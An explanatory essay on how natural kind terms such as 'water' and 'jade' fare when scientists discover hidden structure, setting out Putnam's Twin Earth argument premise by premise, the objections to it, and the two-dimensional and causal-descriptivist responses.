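# Jade, Water and Twin Earth: How Natural Kind Terms Fare When Hidden Structure Is Discovered

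## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Long after people began using the word "jade", mineralogists found that it covered two different minerals, and speakers went on calling both jade. People also used the word "water" long before anyone knew what water was made of, yet the dominant view in philosophy is that "water" covers only H2O. On this view, a liquid with a different composition would not be water, however closely it resembled the liquid in lakes and taps.

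Philosophers of language study what connects a word with the things it applies to. Philosophers of science study which ways of sorting things reflect the world and which reflect only human habits and needs. Both questions arise when scientists discover what a familiar substance is made of, and people have to say for the first time which samples the old word applied to. The answer matters to anyone who cares about the substance under its old name. Jade, for example, turned out to be two minerals, so a jade collector has to include or exclude the second one, and so would a machine whose designers had told it to gather jade.

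### Natural kinds and their names

A natural kind is a grouping that supports explanation and prediction because its members share something in nature, not just because people group them. Koslicki (2008), in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms*, gives the example of copper. Every piece tested has conducted electricity, so we have good reason to expect that the next piece will too. The grouping "objects now in my visual field" supports no such inference, because its members need have nothing else in common. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill drew the same contrast between white things, which he thought shared little beyond their whiteness, and sulphur, about which chemists keep finding out more.

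The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists several stricter criteria that philosophers have proposed, some of them contentious. Natural kinds should figure in laws of nature. If two kinds share members, one should contain the other. Kinds should also not shade gradually into one another. For example, a chlorine atom has seventeen protons and an argon atom has eighteen, with no element in between. Chemical elements meet these criteria well, but biological species, once the standard example of natural kinds, have more trouble meeting them.

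Conventionalists doubt that nature favours any grouping, and hold that a botanist's classification is no more natural than a cook's. John Dupré instead defends what he calls promiscuous realism, the view that the world contains many real groupings that cut across each other and that different interests pick out different ones. Gardeners count calla lilies as lilies while botanists place them outside the genus *Lilium*, and on Dupré's view both are right. If he is right, a given sample may belong to several kinds rather than just one, which will matter when we discuss samples.

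A natural kind term is a word, such as "water" or "gold", that people use with the aim of naming a natural kind. They can fail, as they did with "phlogiston", the eighteenth-century name for a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off, because no such substance exists. The category of natural kind terms is a recent invention. Wikforss notes in *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?* that nobody seems to have used the label before the 1970s. We therefore need an argument to show that people who said "water" or "jade" in 1700 were trying to name a natural kind, and not just using the word for stuff that looked and behaved a certain way.

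A thing's microstructure is the composition and arrangement of its small parts, such as its molecules or the protons in its atoms. Its surface properties are the ones people can notice or use without knowing the microstructure, such as its look, taste, hardness and function.

### Descriptions, samples and chains of speakers

The extension of a word is everything the word correctly applies to. According to descriptivism, a description that users associate with the word determines its extension. Koslicki's example is "tiger", with a description something like "four-legged, meat-eating, cat-like animal with a tawny coat and black stripes". On this view, a thing is a tiger if and only if it fits the description, so a person who understands the word can know that tigers have four legs without examining one. Immanuel Kant seems to have thought this way about gold, which he took to be a yellow metal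 by its concept. Later descriptivists required a thing to have only enough of a cluster of properties. A description could in principle mention microstructure, but speakers who knew no chemistry could describe only surface properties.

The American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam attacked this view in the 1970s. Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980), based on lectures from 1970, offers two counterexamples. Suppose the explorers who first reported tigers suffered from an optical illusion, and tigers really have three legs. Kripke thinks we would conclude that tigers have three legs, not that there are no tigers. Suppose instead that travellers find an animal with every outward mark of a tiger but the insides of a reptile. Kripke thinks we would refuse to call it a tiger. If he is right, fitting the description is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a tiger. Both counterexamples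 rest on his judgement of what speakers would say, so a reader who expects speakers to react differently has no reason yet to give up descriptivism.

Kripke replaced descriptions with samples and history. A word is first attached to a kind in a baptism, a real or idealised event in which somebody uses samples to pick out the kind. For gold, he imagines a speaker who declares it to be "the substance instantiated by the items over there", or by almost all of them, since a few may be fool's gold. The word then applies to anything found later that bears the same-kind relation to the samples, meaning that it belongs to the same kind as they do. Nobody at the baptism has to know what makes something a member of that kind, which chemists may discover centuries later.

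The word then passes from speaker to speaker. Each new user has to intend to use it as the previous one did; someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new use. A speaker with that intention needs to know very little about the thing to refer to it. Kripke describes a man who has picked up Richard Feynman's name, knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist, and could hardly tell him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. The man still refers to Feynman, because the chain of speakers leads back to Feynman. In the same way, a person who has never seen gold can talk about gold.

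Descriptions keep a smaller role in this causal picture. LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), illustrates this with the naming of species. When Henry Fairfield Osborn published the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905, he attached it to the species of a particular fossil specimen, and the word "species" ruled out larger groupings such as the dinosaurs. A description can even replace the specimen, since a biologist might name whatever species left certain footprints. That description fixes what the name refers to but does not give its meaning, because the species could have existed without leaving those footprints.

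If the causal picture is right, two people with the same thoughts in their heads could use the same word to refer to different substances, because different substances surrounded them when they learned it. This is semantic externalism, the view that what a word means or refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community. In his best-known argument for it, Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where a liquid that seems just like water has a different composition.

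Kripke also holds that "water" is a rigid designator, a term that picks out the same thing or kind in every possible situation in which it picks out anything. The name "Nixon" is rigid, since someone who asks what Nixon would have done after losing the 1968 election is still asking about Nixon. "The President of the United States in 1970" is not rigid, because it would have picked out Hubert Humphrey if he had won that election. If "water" is rigid and water is in fact H2O, there is no possible situation in which water is something else, even though chemists had to discover this and could, for all they knew beforehand, have discovered otherwise. Koslicki accepts the arguments that natural kind terms are not disguised descriptions, but thinks extra premises are needed to show that these terms are rigid.

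Philosophers still dispute how much of the causal picture survives. Kripke himself called it a better picture and declined to call it a theory. He conceded that baptism is partly a fiction, since various people may have discovered gold independently and nobody can say which pieces made up the original sample. Häggqvist and Wikforss, in *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2018), argue that the account depends on micro-essentialism, the doctrine that a hidden structure makes each kind what it is, and that this doctrine is untenable. Raatikainen (2021), in *Natural kind terms again*, replies that the externalist account is stronger than they allow. The account's two founders also disagreed on some points. *Externalism without Essentialism* distinguishes Putnam's position from Kripke's, and Putnam came to reject the claim that water is necessarily H2O.

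### Splits, merges and re-extension

A split is the discovery that one concept covered two or more kinds. For example, the people of an island might carve and trade a blue stone they call velt. Their concept of velt splits when a chemist finds that velt from the north shore is a copper mineral and velt from the south shore is a cobalt mineral, alike in colour and hardness.

A merge is the discovery that two or more concepts covered one kind. Suppose the same islanders cure fish with a grey powder they call murr and make necklaces from a clear crystal they call tel. The chemist dissolves some of each and finds that they are the same compound, ground fine in murr and left whole in tel.

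In both cases, a question about words remains after the chemistry is finished. Re-extension is settling, by discovery or decision, what an old concept applies to after a split or merge. After the split, the islanders might say that there are two sorts of velt. They might keep the word for the northern stone, if most of the old carvings came from there, and call the southern stone false velt. Or they might stop using the word whenever anything important depends on it. After the merge, they could call both forms murr, or keep both words as names for two forms of one substance.

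The causal picture gives less guidance about splits than one might expect. *Naming and Necessity* has a clear rule for a sample in which a few items turn out to be a different substance, which is that those items were never gold. If the sample turns out to be more deeply mixed, Kripke writes only that "reactions can vary". We may say that there are two kinds of gold, or we may drop the word, and he does not claim to have listed every possibility. How we apply the term can therefore depend heavily on the proportions in the original sample, which nobody recorded.

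Kripke discusses a case close to a merge, where what we say may depend on another accident, the order in which people named things. Suppose observers take some items for a new kind, K, because they wrongly believe that the items have a feature no known kind has. The items turn out to belong to a familiar kind, L. Kripke thinks we would then say that K does not exist. If nobody had yet identified L, he adds, we might well have said that K exists and that we had been wrong about the feature. The items and their microstructure are the same in both versions.

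For anyone who acts on the concept, discovering hidden structure affects decisions as well as vocabulary. A world model is the set of states, objects and regularities an agent uses to predict and evaluate. Before the chemist landed, the islanders' world model contained one blue stone with one price. Now it contains two stones, and the islanders cannot tell from the old price whether it applied to both.

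### Four answers to "what did the concept follow?"

For any word that has been through a split or a merge, we can ask what had all along determined which things it applied to. There are four main answers, and the right one may vary from word to word.

1. *Microstructure.* The word always applied to whatever had the inner makeup of the typical samples, although nobody could have said what that makeup was. LaPorte, who rejects this answer as a general account, describes the tradition behind it: scientists discover what the kind is, and earlier speakers who applied the word to stuff of another composition were simply wrong. The evidence to look for is retraction. Speakers who learn the chemistry should treat their own earlier statements as mistakes, even about samples that had served them perfectly well, and should refuse the word to a lookalike when the difference costs them nothing.

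2. *Surface properties.* The carver's eye and the cook's tongue were the final test, and the chemist only found out what lay underneath. Speakers who hear of a hidden difference should then find it interesting and change nothing. They should also withhold the word from a substance that has the right microstructure but the wrong look or use.

3. *Both, as separate senses.* The word had one use for composition and another for appearance or function, and people moved between them without noticing. The best evidence would be a single speaker who accepts the word for some stuff in one setting, rejects it for the same stuff in another, and sees no contradiction. Senses are cheap to postulate, since a philosopher can explain away almost any awkward verdict by adding one. This answer therefore needs a steady pattern that varies with the setting, and scattered disagreement between speakers will not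 do.

4. *Nothing, until someone decided.* Past use left the new case open. Philosophers call this condition open texture: a word's established meaning leaves some unforeseen cases undecided, even where nothing is a matter of degree. LaPorte thinks it is common in science. Researchers look into the samples, find several kinds that the word could plausibly name, and refine the word in the light of facts that its first users could not have foreseen. On this answer, well-informed speakers should hesitate or disagree when the discovery is fresh, and communities with the same samples and the same facts may settle differently. There may be a record of the settling, such as a vote or a court ruling, and it may show whether experts decided or whether trade and convenience did.

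The same behaviour can fit more than one answer. If the islanders go on calling both stones velt, they may have cared only about the blue colour all along, or they may have faced an open question and chosen not to disrupt the market. A decision can also look like a discovery in hindsight. Once a community has restricted a word, it teaches its children that the excluded stuff never was the thing, and the children then give exactly the verdicts that the microstructure answer predicts. What people said in the first years after a discovery, before usage settled, is therefore better evidence than the judgements of later generations.

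## Twin Earth: Putnam's argument step by step

Twin Earth is the best-known case for the microstructure answer, although Putnam invented it to attack a theory of meaning and could have used a substance other than water. He first told the story in a short symposium paper, *Meaning and Reference* (1973), and retold it at greater length in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975).

Putnam attacks two assumptions that he finds in nearly all earlier work on meaning. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state. The second is that a word's meaning fixes its extension, so that two words with the same meaning must apply to the same things. (Words that apply to the same things can still differ in meaning, as "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" do if every animal with one organ also has the other.) Together the assumptions imply that two people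 in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things, and Putnam describes two people for whom this is false.

Putnam uses "psychological state" in a narrow sense, covering only states that require nothing to exist except the person who is in them. Ordinary jealousy is not narrow, because nobody can be jealous of a rival who does not exist. Without this restriction, living beside lakes of H2O could be part of a state of mind, and the two people would be in different psychological states from the start.

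### The story

Putnam imagines a planet elsewhere in the galaxy that is almost exactly like Earth, where many people even speak English. The inhabitants use the word "water" for the liquid that fills their lakes and falls as rain. It tastes like water and quenches thirst, and nobody could tell it from water at normal temperatures and pressures, but it has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ.

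A spaceship from Earth arrives on Twin Earth. The crew at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets. When they discover the composition of the local liquid, they correct themselves and report that on Twin Earth the word "water" means XYZ. A crew from Twin Earth visiting Earth would make the matching correction. Putnam thinks both crews are right. There is no water on Twin Earth in the sense that "water" has on Earth.

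The spaceship story alone does not refute the two assumptions, because people who know the chemistry of their own planet hold different beliefs about what they call "water". Putnam therefore goes back to about 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the composition of the liquid. He picks a typical English speaker on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth, and calls both Oscar, though later writers call the second Twin Oscar. Whatever Oscar believes about water, Twin Oscar believes about the liquid in his lakes. We may even suppose that they have the same feelings and interior monologue. Putnam still holds that Oscar's word applied to H2O and Twin Oscar's to XYZ, just as in 1950, and that the two communities needed about fifty more years to find out that they understood the word differently.

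### The premises

The argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. In 1750 Oscar and Twin Oscar are in the same narrow psychological state when they use the word "water".
2. Oscar's word applies to H2O and not to XYZ, while Twin Oscar's applies to XYZ and not to H2O.
3. Words with different extensions have different meanings.
4. So, by 2 and 3, "water" means one thing for Oscar and another for Twin Oscar.
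5. So, by 1 and 4, a speaker's narrow psychological state does not fix what the speaker's words mean.

Premise 2 relies on the judgement that XYZ is not water. In the lecture notes *Putnam*, Cohen (2008) calls this intuition "crucial to [Putnam's] entire argument". The premise needs two judgements, that XYZ is not water as we use the word now and that it was not water as the word was used in 1750. Someone could accept the first and reject the second on the grounds that chemists narrowed the word's meaning around 1800.

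A critic could also reject premise 3 and hold that "water" means the same on both planets but applies to different liquids, just as "I" means the same for everyone but refers to whoever says it. The conclusion about meaning would then not follow. But premises 1 and 2 would still show that psychological states do not fix extension, so the two old assumptions could not both be true.

*Meaning and Reference* gives a short argument against this reply. Suppose the people of Twin Earth came to pronounce their word "water" as "quaxel". Changing a word's pronunciation doesn't change its meaning, so the critic has to accept that "quaxel" and "water" mean the same even though they name different liquids. Putnam finds this highly counterintuitive, but a critic who takes the comparison with "I" seriously may not mind it.

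### Pointing at a glass

To explain why Oscar's word excluded a liquid that he could not have told from water, Putnam starts with how we teach such words. A teacher points to a glass and says "this liquid is called water", which philosophers call an ostensive definition. The teacher presupposes that the liquid in the glass is the same liquid as most of what people nearby have called "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, the presupposition is false and the teacher does not want the definition to stand. If the presupposition is true, a thing is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass.

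Being the same liquid is a special case of the same-kind relation, and later research can overturn any answer scientists give about whether two samples are the same liquid. An English speaker in 1750 who came across XYZ might well have called it water. In Putnam's view, that speaker would have been using the word in today's sense and would have been wrong to think XYZ was the same liquid as the water in Lake Michigan.

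The pointing gesture could set either of two rules for other possible situations, or "worlds":

- *Rule A.* For every world W and everything x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample pointed to in W.
- *Rule B.* For every world W and everything x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the sample pointed to in the actual world.

Under Rule A, "water" has a constant meaning and picks out XYZ in any world where XYZ fills the glass. Under Rule B, our own sample is the standard in every world, so XYZ is not water in any of them. Putnam thinks we intend Rule B, which makes "water" a rigid designator. He also says the word has an "unnoticed indexical component", meaning that its extension depends on the speaker's surroundings, as the extension of "here" does.

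Rule B excludes XYZ only if a difference in composition makes a different liquid. For Putnam, two samples are the same liquid when both are liquids and they share their important physical properties, and which properties are important depends on our interests. Composition is normally what matters, but he allows that someone who is using XYZ as water may sometimes call it water.

What counts as water also depends on the local samples. Putnam says that if H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, there would have been two kinds of water. If the samples had shared no hidden structure, anything with enough of the surface properties would have counted as water. He compares this to diseases, some of which turned out to be only clusters of symptoms, while tuberculosis turned out to have a common cause. XYZ therefore fails to count as water partly because our lakes contained none of it, and only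 in contexts where composition matters.

### Meaning in four parts

Putnam gives up the first assumption and keeps the second. He then has to say what a meaning is, if it is not something in the speaker's mind. He proposes that a description of a word's meaning should have at least four components, which for "water" look roughly like this:

| Component | "Water" on Earth | "Water" on Twin Earth |
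|---|---|---|
| Syntactic markers | mass noun, concrete | the same |
| Semantic markers | natural kind, liquid | the same |
| Stereotype | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | the same |
| Extension | H2O, give or take impurities | XYZ, give or take impurities |

Syntactic markers give the word's grammar. Semantic markers place it in a broad category that speakers would hardly ever revise. We can easily imagine a tiger without stripes, but find it hard to imagine that tigers are not animals. The stereotype is a conventional idea of a typical member, and a community expects anyone who uses the word to know it. It can be badly wrong, as when the New England stereotype of a witch three hundred years ago included a pact with Satan.

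The first three components describe what a competent speaker must know, and Oscar and Twin Oscar match on all of them. The extension is different. Writing "H2O" in the last row specifies what Oscar's word applied to and does not imply that he knew any chemistry.

Because the four-part account makes extension part of meaning, any difference in extension is a difference in meaning. This makes premise 3 true by definition, so the account cannot be evidence for it. Putnam presents the account as a proposal and accepts that it has odd results. For example, a bilingual speaker may know both "beech" and the German "Buche" without knowing that they are synonyms.

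### Bodies and molecules

Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar's body is full of H2O and Twin Oscar's is full of XYZ, and the two men cannot be exact duplicates. This objection barely weakens the argument, because Putnam says in both versions of the paper that the story does not depend on exact copies. Premise 1 requires only that the two men share their narrow psychological states. The philosophers Putnam attacks thought that even a mind without a body could be in such a state, so they cannot explain the difference in what the two men's words mean by the liquid in their brain cells. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, avoids the problem by defining twins as functional and phenomenal duplicates, who work in the same way and have the same experiences whatever they are made of.

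In a companion story, Twin Earth's pots and pans are made of molybdenum, which the inhabitants call "aluminum", and only an expert could tell them from our aluminum ones. Putnam uses this case mainly to show how much speakers rely on experts, but it also answers the objection, because neither metal makes up much of anyone's body.

A chemist might object that XYZ could not exist. Water boils, freezes and dissolves salt as it does because of its molecules, and a long, complicated molecule would hardly behave the same way. In *Natural Kind Essentialism Revisited*, Tahko identifies two assumptions behind the story. One is that two samples belong to the same chemical substance if and only if they have the same microstructure. The other is that microstructures and full sets of chemical properties do not correspond one to one. If they do, nothing could share all of water's chemical properties without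 being H2O.

The objection does rule out an XYZ that behaves exactly like water, but Putnam's argument does not need one. He asks only that people cannot tell the liquids apart at normal temperatures and pressures, and for premise 1 it is enough that nobody in 1750 had noticed a difference. XYZ may differ from water in many laboratory tests, and it should differ in some. A liquid that matched water in every reaction and measurement would share most of the properties a chemist could call important, which would make it harder to defend the judgement that it is not water.

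### One concept for both liquids

Several philosophers have rejected premise 2. Eddy Zemach argued in 1976 that "water" could have covered both liquids. Mellor (1977), in *Natural kinds*, and Crane (1991), in *All The Difference in the World*, also deny that the word must have had different extensions on the two planets. If people in 1750 used "water" for any liquid that looked, tasted and behaved in the familiar way, then H2O and XYZ both counted as water on both planets, Oscar and Twin Oscar applied the word to the same things, and the argument fails at premise 2. The spaceship crew would then have discovered that water comes in two compositions. Mellor sees no reason why all water should share one microstructure. He concludes that Twin Earth does not refute theories in the tradition of the German logician Gottlob Frege, which hold that the sense speakers grasp determines what a word applies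 to.

Heavy water seems to support these critics. It contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and after its discovery people accepted it as a kind of water. Cohen, who shares Putnam's intuition, replies that the cases differ. Heavy water had always made up about one part in 6,500 of the water on Earth, so its discovery taught us something about the stuff we already called "water", which contained no XYZ. The difference is real, but it counts against XYZ being water only if what "water" refers to depends on the composition of local samples, which the critics deny. Mellor's complaint about essences is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him in connection with the charge that nobody can motivate an appeal to essences without begging the question.

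Putnam has a better reply, which he gives for gold. He imagines a piece of metal that is not gold but passed every test known to Archimedes. If we had melted it in front of Archimedes and it had separated into two metals, he would have seen it behave unlike everything else he called gold, and would eventually have concluded that it might not be gold. Putnam has no doubt that Archimedes would have agreed that it was not gold if we had then explained its structure to him. The microstructure answer predicts this kind of retraction. However, Putnam concedes that we cannot be certain that ancient Greek words worked like ours, and his evidence is again his own judgement of what a speaker would say. The case also transfers imperfectly to water, because people who buy false gold lose money, whereas Oscar could drink and wash in XYZ all his life without being worse off.

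Putnam also had a reason from the philosophy of science for wanting extensions to stay fixed. Fonseca (2015), in *Sobre o externalismo semântico de Hilary Putnam*, traces Putnam's externalism to his defence of scientific realism, the view that our best theories describe things that really exist, including things nobody can observe. If each new theory of heat changed what "temperature" referred to, later physicists would be talking about something different from earlier ones, not learning more about the same thing. A stable extension avoids this result, but it does not have to be narrow. If "water" always covered both liquids, chemists still made progress when they learned what each consists of.

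In *Externalism without Essentialism*, Jacob McDowell argues that Putnam's own position cannot support premise 2. He thinks that without Kripke's essentialism, Putnam lacks a sufficiently general notion of "same substance" to exclude XYZ. The clause about interests adds to the problem. If importance depends on what people care about, and most people in 1750 cared about drinking, washing and sailing, Putnam needs a further reason why composition should have determined what counted as the same substance for them.

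These objections leave much of the argument intact, because Putnam needs only one word that works as he describes. Someone in 1750 could have said, "I use 'water' to mean any liquid with the same inner makeup as this." If a twin had said the same over a glass of XYZ, premise 2 would have been true of the pair, and they could still have shared all their narrow psychological states. Even philosophers who defend description theories can accept this result by mentioning the local sample in the description. It remains uncertain whether ordinary people used "water" that way before they knew any chemistry. Putnam gives his own judgment on that question in his story, and researchers have since asked ordinary speakers for theirs.

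### Translating Twin Earth English

Putnam later became more relaxed about when the two planets' words differ in meaning. Putnam (1982), in *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'*, a reply of barely a page to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, considers a man on Twin Earth who says that there is a glass of water on the table. Putnam would translate the man's word as "water". Sometimes he would add a footnote to explain that the liquid is XYZ and sometimes he would not bother, depending on why he was translating. In one type of case he treats the Twin Earth word as the same word as ours, and in the other as a word with a different meaning. (As printed, the footnote goes with "the same word", although one would expect the opposite.)

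Putnam still holds that dictionary compilers should count the two words as different in meaning because they apply to different liquids. But he adds that no good translator relies too heavily on dictionary meanings. Premise 3 thus looks more like a sensible policy for dictionaries than a rule for every use of the word "meaning". A translator must include the footnote in a Twin Earth chemistry textbook but can leave it out when helping a visitor from Twin Earth order a drink.

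## Description theories that accept the Twin Earth verdict

A description such as "clear, tasteless liquid that quenches thirst" fits H2O and XYZ equally well, so it cannot make Oscar's word and Twin Oscar's word apply to different liquids. Descriptivists can solve this problem by including the speaker's surroundings in the description. Suppose both men associate "water" with "the stuff that actually fills the lakes around here and causes our use of the word". They have the same description in mind, but it fits H2O when Oscar uses it and XYZ when Twin Oscar does. A descriptivist can therefore accept Putnam's verdict about the two liquids and still hold that a description determines what each word applies to.

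The phrase "around here" ties the description to the speaker's location. "Actually" makes it rigid, so Oscar's description picks out H2O even in possible situations where XYZ fills the lakes. The clause about causes helps speakers who know little about lakes. "Stuff" has to mean something like "chemical kind", since otherwise any liquid in the lakes would fit the description.

Philosophers had a reason to look for such descriptions besides wanting to keep an old theory. *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023) describes the worry that knowing what a natural kind term means seems to take more than being able to use it to designate the right kind.

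### Lewis, Kroon and Jackson

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, starts with a detective who announces that Jack the Ripper did various things. The detective is guessing that one person did them all, and stipulating that "Jack the Ripper" names that person. Lewis thinks many words get their reference this way, from a theory stated in words that people already understand. In *Naming the Colours* he gives the example of "entropy", which names whatever plays a certain role in thermodynamics.

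The theory behind a word may mention the speaker's planet, the speaker's own uses of the word, and what causes those uses. Someone who knows almost nothing about beeches can still think of them as the trees that cause, by a certain route, her own use of "beech tree". Lewis calls a view causal descriptivism if its descriptions are largely causal. He prefers it to a pure causal theory because he thinks causes do not always settle reference, and a causal description can be combined with descriptions of other sorts. The descriptions need not fit perfectly, because a word can refer to the best candidate available.

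In *Causal descriptivism*, Kroon defends a view of the same type. Causal theorists say that a certain relation connects a word to its referent. The descriptivist puts that relation into the description, which becomes roughly "whatever stands in that relation to my use of this word".

The philosopher Frank Jackson offers an explanation of why speakers would share such a description. If someone asks for the salt, you know not to pass the sugar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010), Jackson explains this by a convention that everyone associates roughly the same criterion with "salt". Speakers need not be able to state the criterion, just as they can recognise a grammatical sentence without being able to state the grammar. Jackson also counts the wide agreement about Twin Earth as evidence for his view, since if Putnam's readers judge the case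 alike, they presumably share a criterion that guides their judgement.

### A table for "water"

There are two ways to suppose that our lakes contain XYZ. If we suppose that they really do, and that the chemists have been wrong all along, we should conclude that water is XYZ. Or we can accept that the lakes contain H2O and consider how things would have been if they had contained XYZ. Anyone who shares Putnam's judgement will say that the lakes would then have contained something other than water.

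Two-dimensional semantics records both sorts of judgement in one table. The rows are possible worlds considered as actual, the columns are worlds considered as merely counterfactual, and each cell gives what "water" picks out for that pair of worlds.

| | Counterfactual lakes of H2O | Counterfactual lakes of XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual lakes of H2O | H2O | H2O |
| Actual lakes of XYZ | XYZ | XYZ |

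In the top right cell, our lakes contain H2O and we are describing a world whose lakes contain XYZ. "Water" still refers to H2O, even if that world has none. In the bottom left cell, our lakes turn out to contain XYZ, so the H2O in the other world's lakes is not water.

The primary intension of "water" is the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which is H2O, XYZ. It gives what the word picks out in each world when we take that world as actual. The secondary intension is the row for the actual world, which is H2O, H2O. Let f(V, W) be what "water" picks out in world W if V is actual, and let A be the actual world. The primary intension assigns f(W, W) to each world W, and the secondary intension assigns f(A, W). Jackson calls them the A-intension and the C-intension, for "actual" and "counterfactual". They correspond closely to Putnam's two rules for pointing at a glass, with Rule A giving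 the diagonal and Rule B giving the row.

Putnam's Twin Earth is a planet in our own galaxy, so Oscar and Twin Oscar live in the same possible world. To tell their situations apart, we have to mark a person and a time in that world, like the "you are here" arrow on a map. In *Two-Dimensional Semantics*, Chalmers calls a world marked this way a centred world. One row then represents the world centred on Oscar, and the other represents the same world centred on Twin Oscar.

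The table records Putnam's judgement that XYZ is not water but gives no evidence for it. If speakers use "water" for any liquid with the familiar surface properties, as Mellor thinks they may, both rows read H2O, XYZ. The primary and secondary intensions are then the same, and it makes no difference which world is actual. The framework can therefore represent both the microstructure and surface-properties answers, and only evidence about speakers can show which table is right.

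### Necessary, but learned by experience

Kripke held that "water is H2O" is necessary, although chemists had to discover it. We need a second table, for the sentence, to see how this is possible. "H2O" picks out H2O in every cell, so the sentence is true in every cell where "water" also picks out H2O.

| "Water is H2O" | Counterfactual lakes of H2O | Counterfactual lakes of XYZ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual lakes of H2O | true | true |
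| Actual lakes of XYZ | false | false |

Our lakes contain H2O, so the top row is ours. The sentence is true throughout that row, so it is necessary. But the diagonal has "true" followed by "false", so the sentence would be false if our lakes had turned out to contain XYZ. Nobody could rule that out by reflecting on the word "water", so chemists had to find out which row we are in.

The reverse happens with "Julius", which the British philosopher Gareth Evans introduced as a name for whoever invented the zip. We can know without investigation that if any one person invented the zip, Julius did, so that sentence is true all along its diagonal. It is false in some cells of our row, because somebody else might have invented the zip.

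Lewis holds in *Reduction of Mind* that the sentence "water is H2O" is associated with two propositions, one necessary and the other contingent and known by experience. He concludes that no proposition is both necessary and known only by experience. Chalmers does not insist on this. He allows propositions with more structure that include both intensions, and such a proposition could be necessary and still need to be discovered.

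### What Oscar and Twin Oscar share

Narrow content is content that two thinkers share whenever they are internally alike, whatever their surroundings. For Chalmers and Jackson, the primary intension of Oscar's thought that water is wet is narrow content, because Twin Oscar's thought has the same primary intension. The two thoughts have different secondary intensions.

In *Narrow Content and Representation*, Jackson illustrates the idea by imagining that he and his duplicate each believe there is an apple on his own head. Only one of them may be right, since they have different heads. But both represent the region above themselves in the same way, and in that sense they believe the same thing. On this account, Oscar and Twin Oscar likewise have the same belief about the liquid around them, but their words refer to different liquids because they are in different places.

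Narrow content can still involve causes outside the thinker. Jackson compares it to lactose intolerance, which means reacting badly to lactose. A person who moved to a place without lactose would still have the condition, and so would an exact duplicate who had always lived there.

Chalmers wants narrow content to explain reasoning. A chemist who doubted in 1800 that water was H2O was doubting something necessary, yet he was not contradicting himself. The primary intension of "water is H2O" explains why his doubt was reasonable, because it is false in a world that his evidence had not excluded, whereas the secondary intension is true in every world. Narrow content also helps explain action. Oscar and Twin Oscar both reach for the glass when thirsty, and we can explain both actions in the same way without knowing which liquid is in the glass.

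Narrow content alone cannot account for belief reports. Oscar's belief that he is hungry shares its primary intension with Twin Oscar's, but one may be true and the other false. Chalmers therefore proposes that a belief report is true if the believer has a thought with the same secondary intension as the reported sentence and a suitable primary intension. Which primary intensions are suitable depends on the context. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, doubts both that we need narrow content and that Lewis's theory provides it.

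Even if Chalmers and Jackson are right, much of Putnam's conclusion stands. Oscar's narrow state fixes what "water" would apply to in each possible setting, but what the word actually applies to also depends on which setting he is in. The dispute is mainly about whether this pattern, which Oscar shares with his twin, counts as a meaning.

### Speakers who know too little

Kripke's best-known case of error concerns Kurt Gödel, whom most people know only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Suppose a man named Schmidt really produced the proof and Gödel stole it. Kripke thinks "Gödel" would still refer to the thief, so the description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" cannot fix the name's reference.

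A causal descriptivist can choose a better description, such as "the man called 'Gödel' by the people from whom I got the name". Chalmers thinks that such descriptions often come close but that somebody can usually find a counterexample. He therefore defines the primary intension by the judgements a speaker should make about a case after learning enough about it, rather than by a description. Kripke's story does not threaten such a theory, because our judgement that the thief is Gödel becomes part of the primary intension of "Gödel".

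The philosophers Alex Byrne and James Pryor object that many speakers have no knowledge that singles out the referent. Chalmers replies that speakers need only be able to identify the referent once they have the relevant facts, and even that ability is idealised, so a child may fail to work out the answer she ought to reach.

A drawback of this reply is that a word's primary intension may vary between speakers who reason differently about the word. Chalmers accepts this, even for "water". The primary intension is therefore not always part of what the word means in English.

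Jackson cannot give up so much, because he uses shared criteria to explain how people understand each other. Kroon, who had defended causal descriptivism himself, later joined the philosopher Laura Schroeter in doubting that speakers know one another's criteria well enough for a convention to exist. The British philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks people can use a word fluently without agreeing on any central point about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson replies that considerable overlap is enough for practical purposes. Overlap would explain why people pass the salt correctly, but they might still disagree about whether an unfamiliar liquid counts as water.

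### Is this the causal theory in disguise?

If "water" refers to whatever causes our use of the word in the right way, the causal relation alone seems to determine what the word refers to. A critic may say that the descriptivist has merely taken the rival theory and put "whatever satisfies the following" in front of it. Anyone could turn any true theory of reference into a description this way.

Descriptivists accept that they can build the causal theory's condition into a description, and they think this helps their case. Philosophers arrived at the causal theory by judging imaginary cases, such as the stolen proof. If ordinary speakers make the same judgements, they already have some grasp of the causal condition. Lewis notes that Kripke grudgingly admitted that a causal description works wherever a causal theory does, although Kripke doubted that either could avoid circularity. The description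 "whatever I refer to as water" would be circular because it takes for granted the reference it should explain. A description that mentions the sound "water" and its causes avoids this obvious circularity.

Jackson frames the disagreement by distinguishing what a word refers to from what makes it refer to that. Both sides may agree that the causal chain leads from "Gödel" to Gödel, but the causal descriptivist holds that the chain is part of how the speaker represents Gödel, while the causal theorist holds that it determines the reference whether or not the speaker has any idea of it. Judgements about cases mainly concern what words refer to, so they do not settle this dispute. People might recognise the referent correctly because they know the causal condition, or the condition might hold without their knowledge playing any part.

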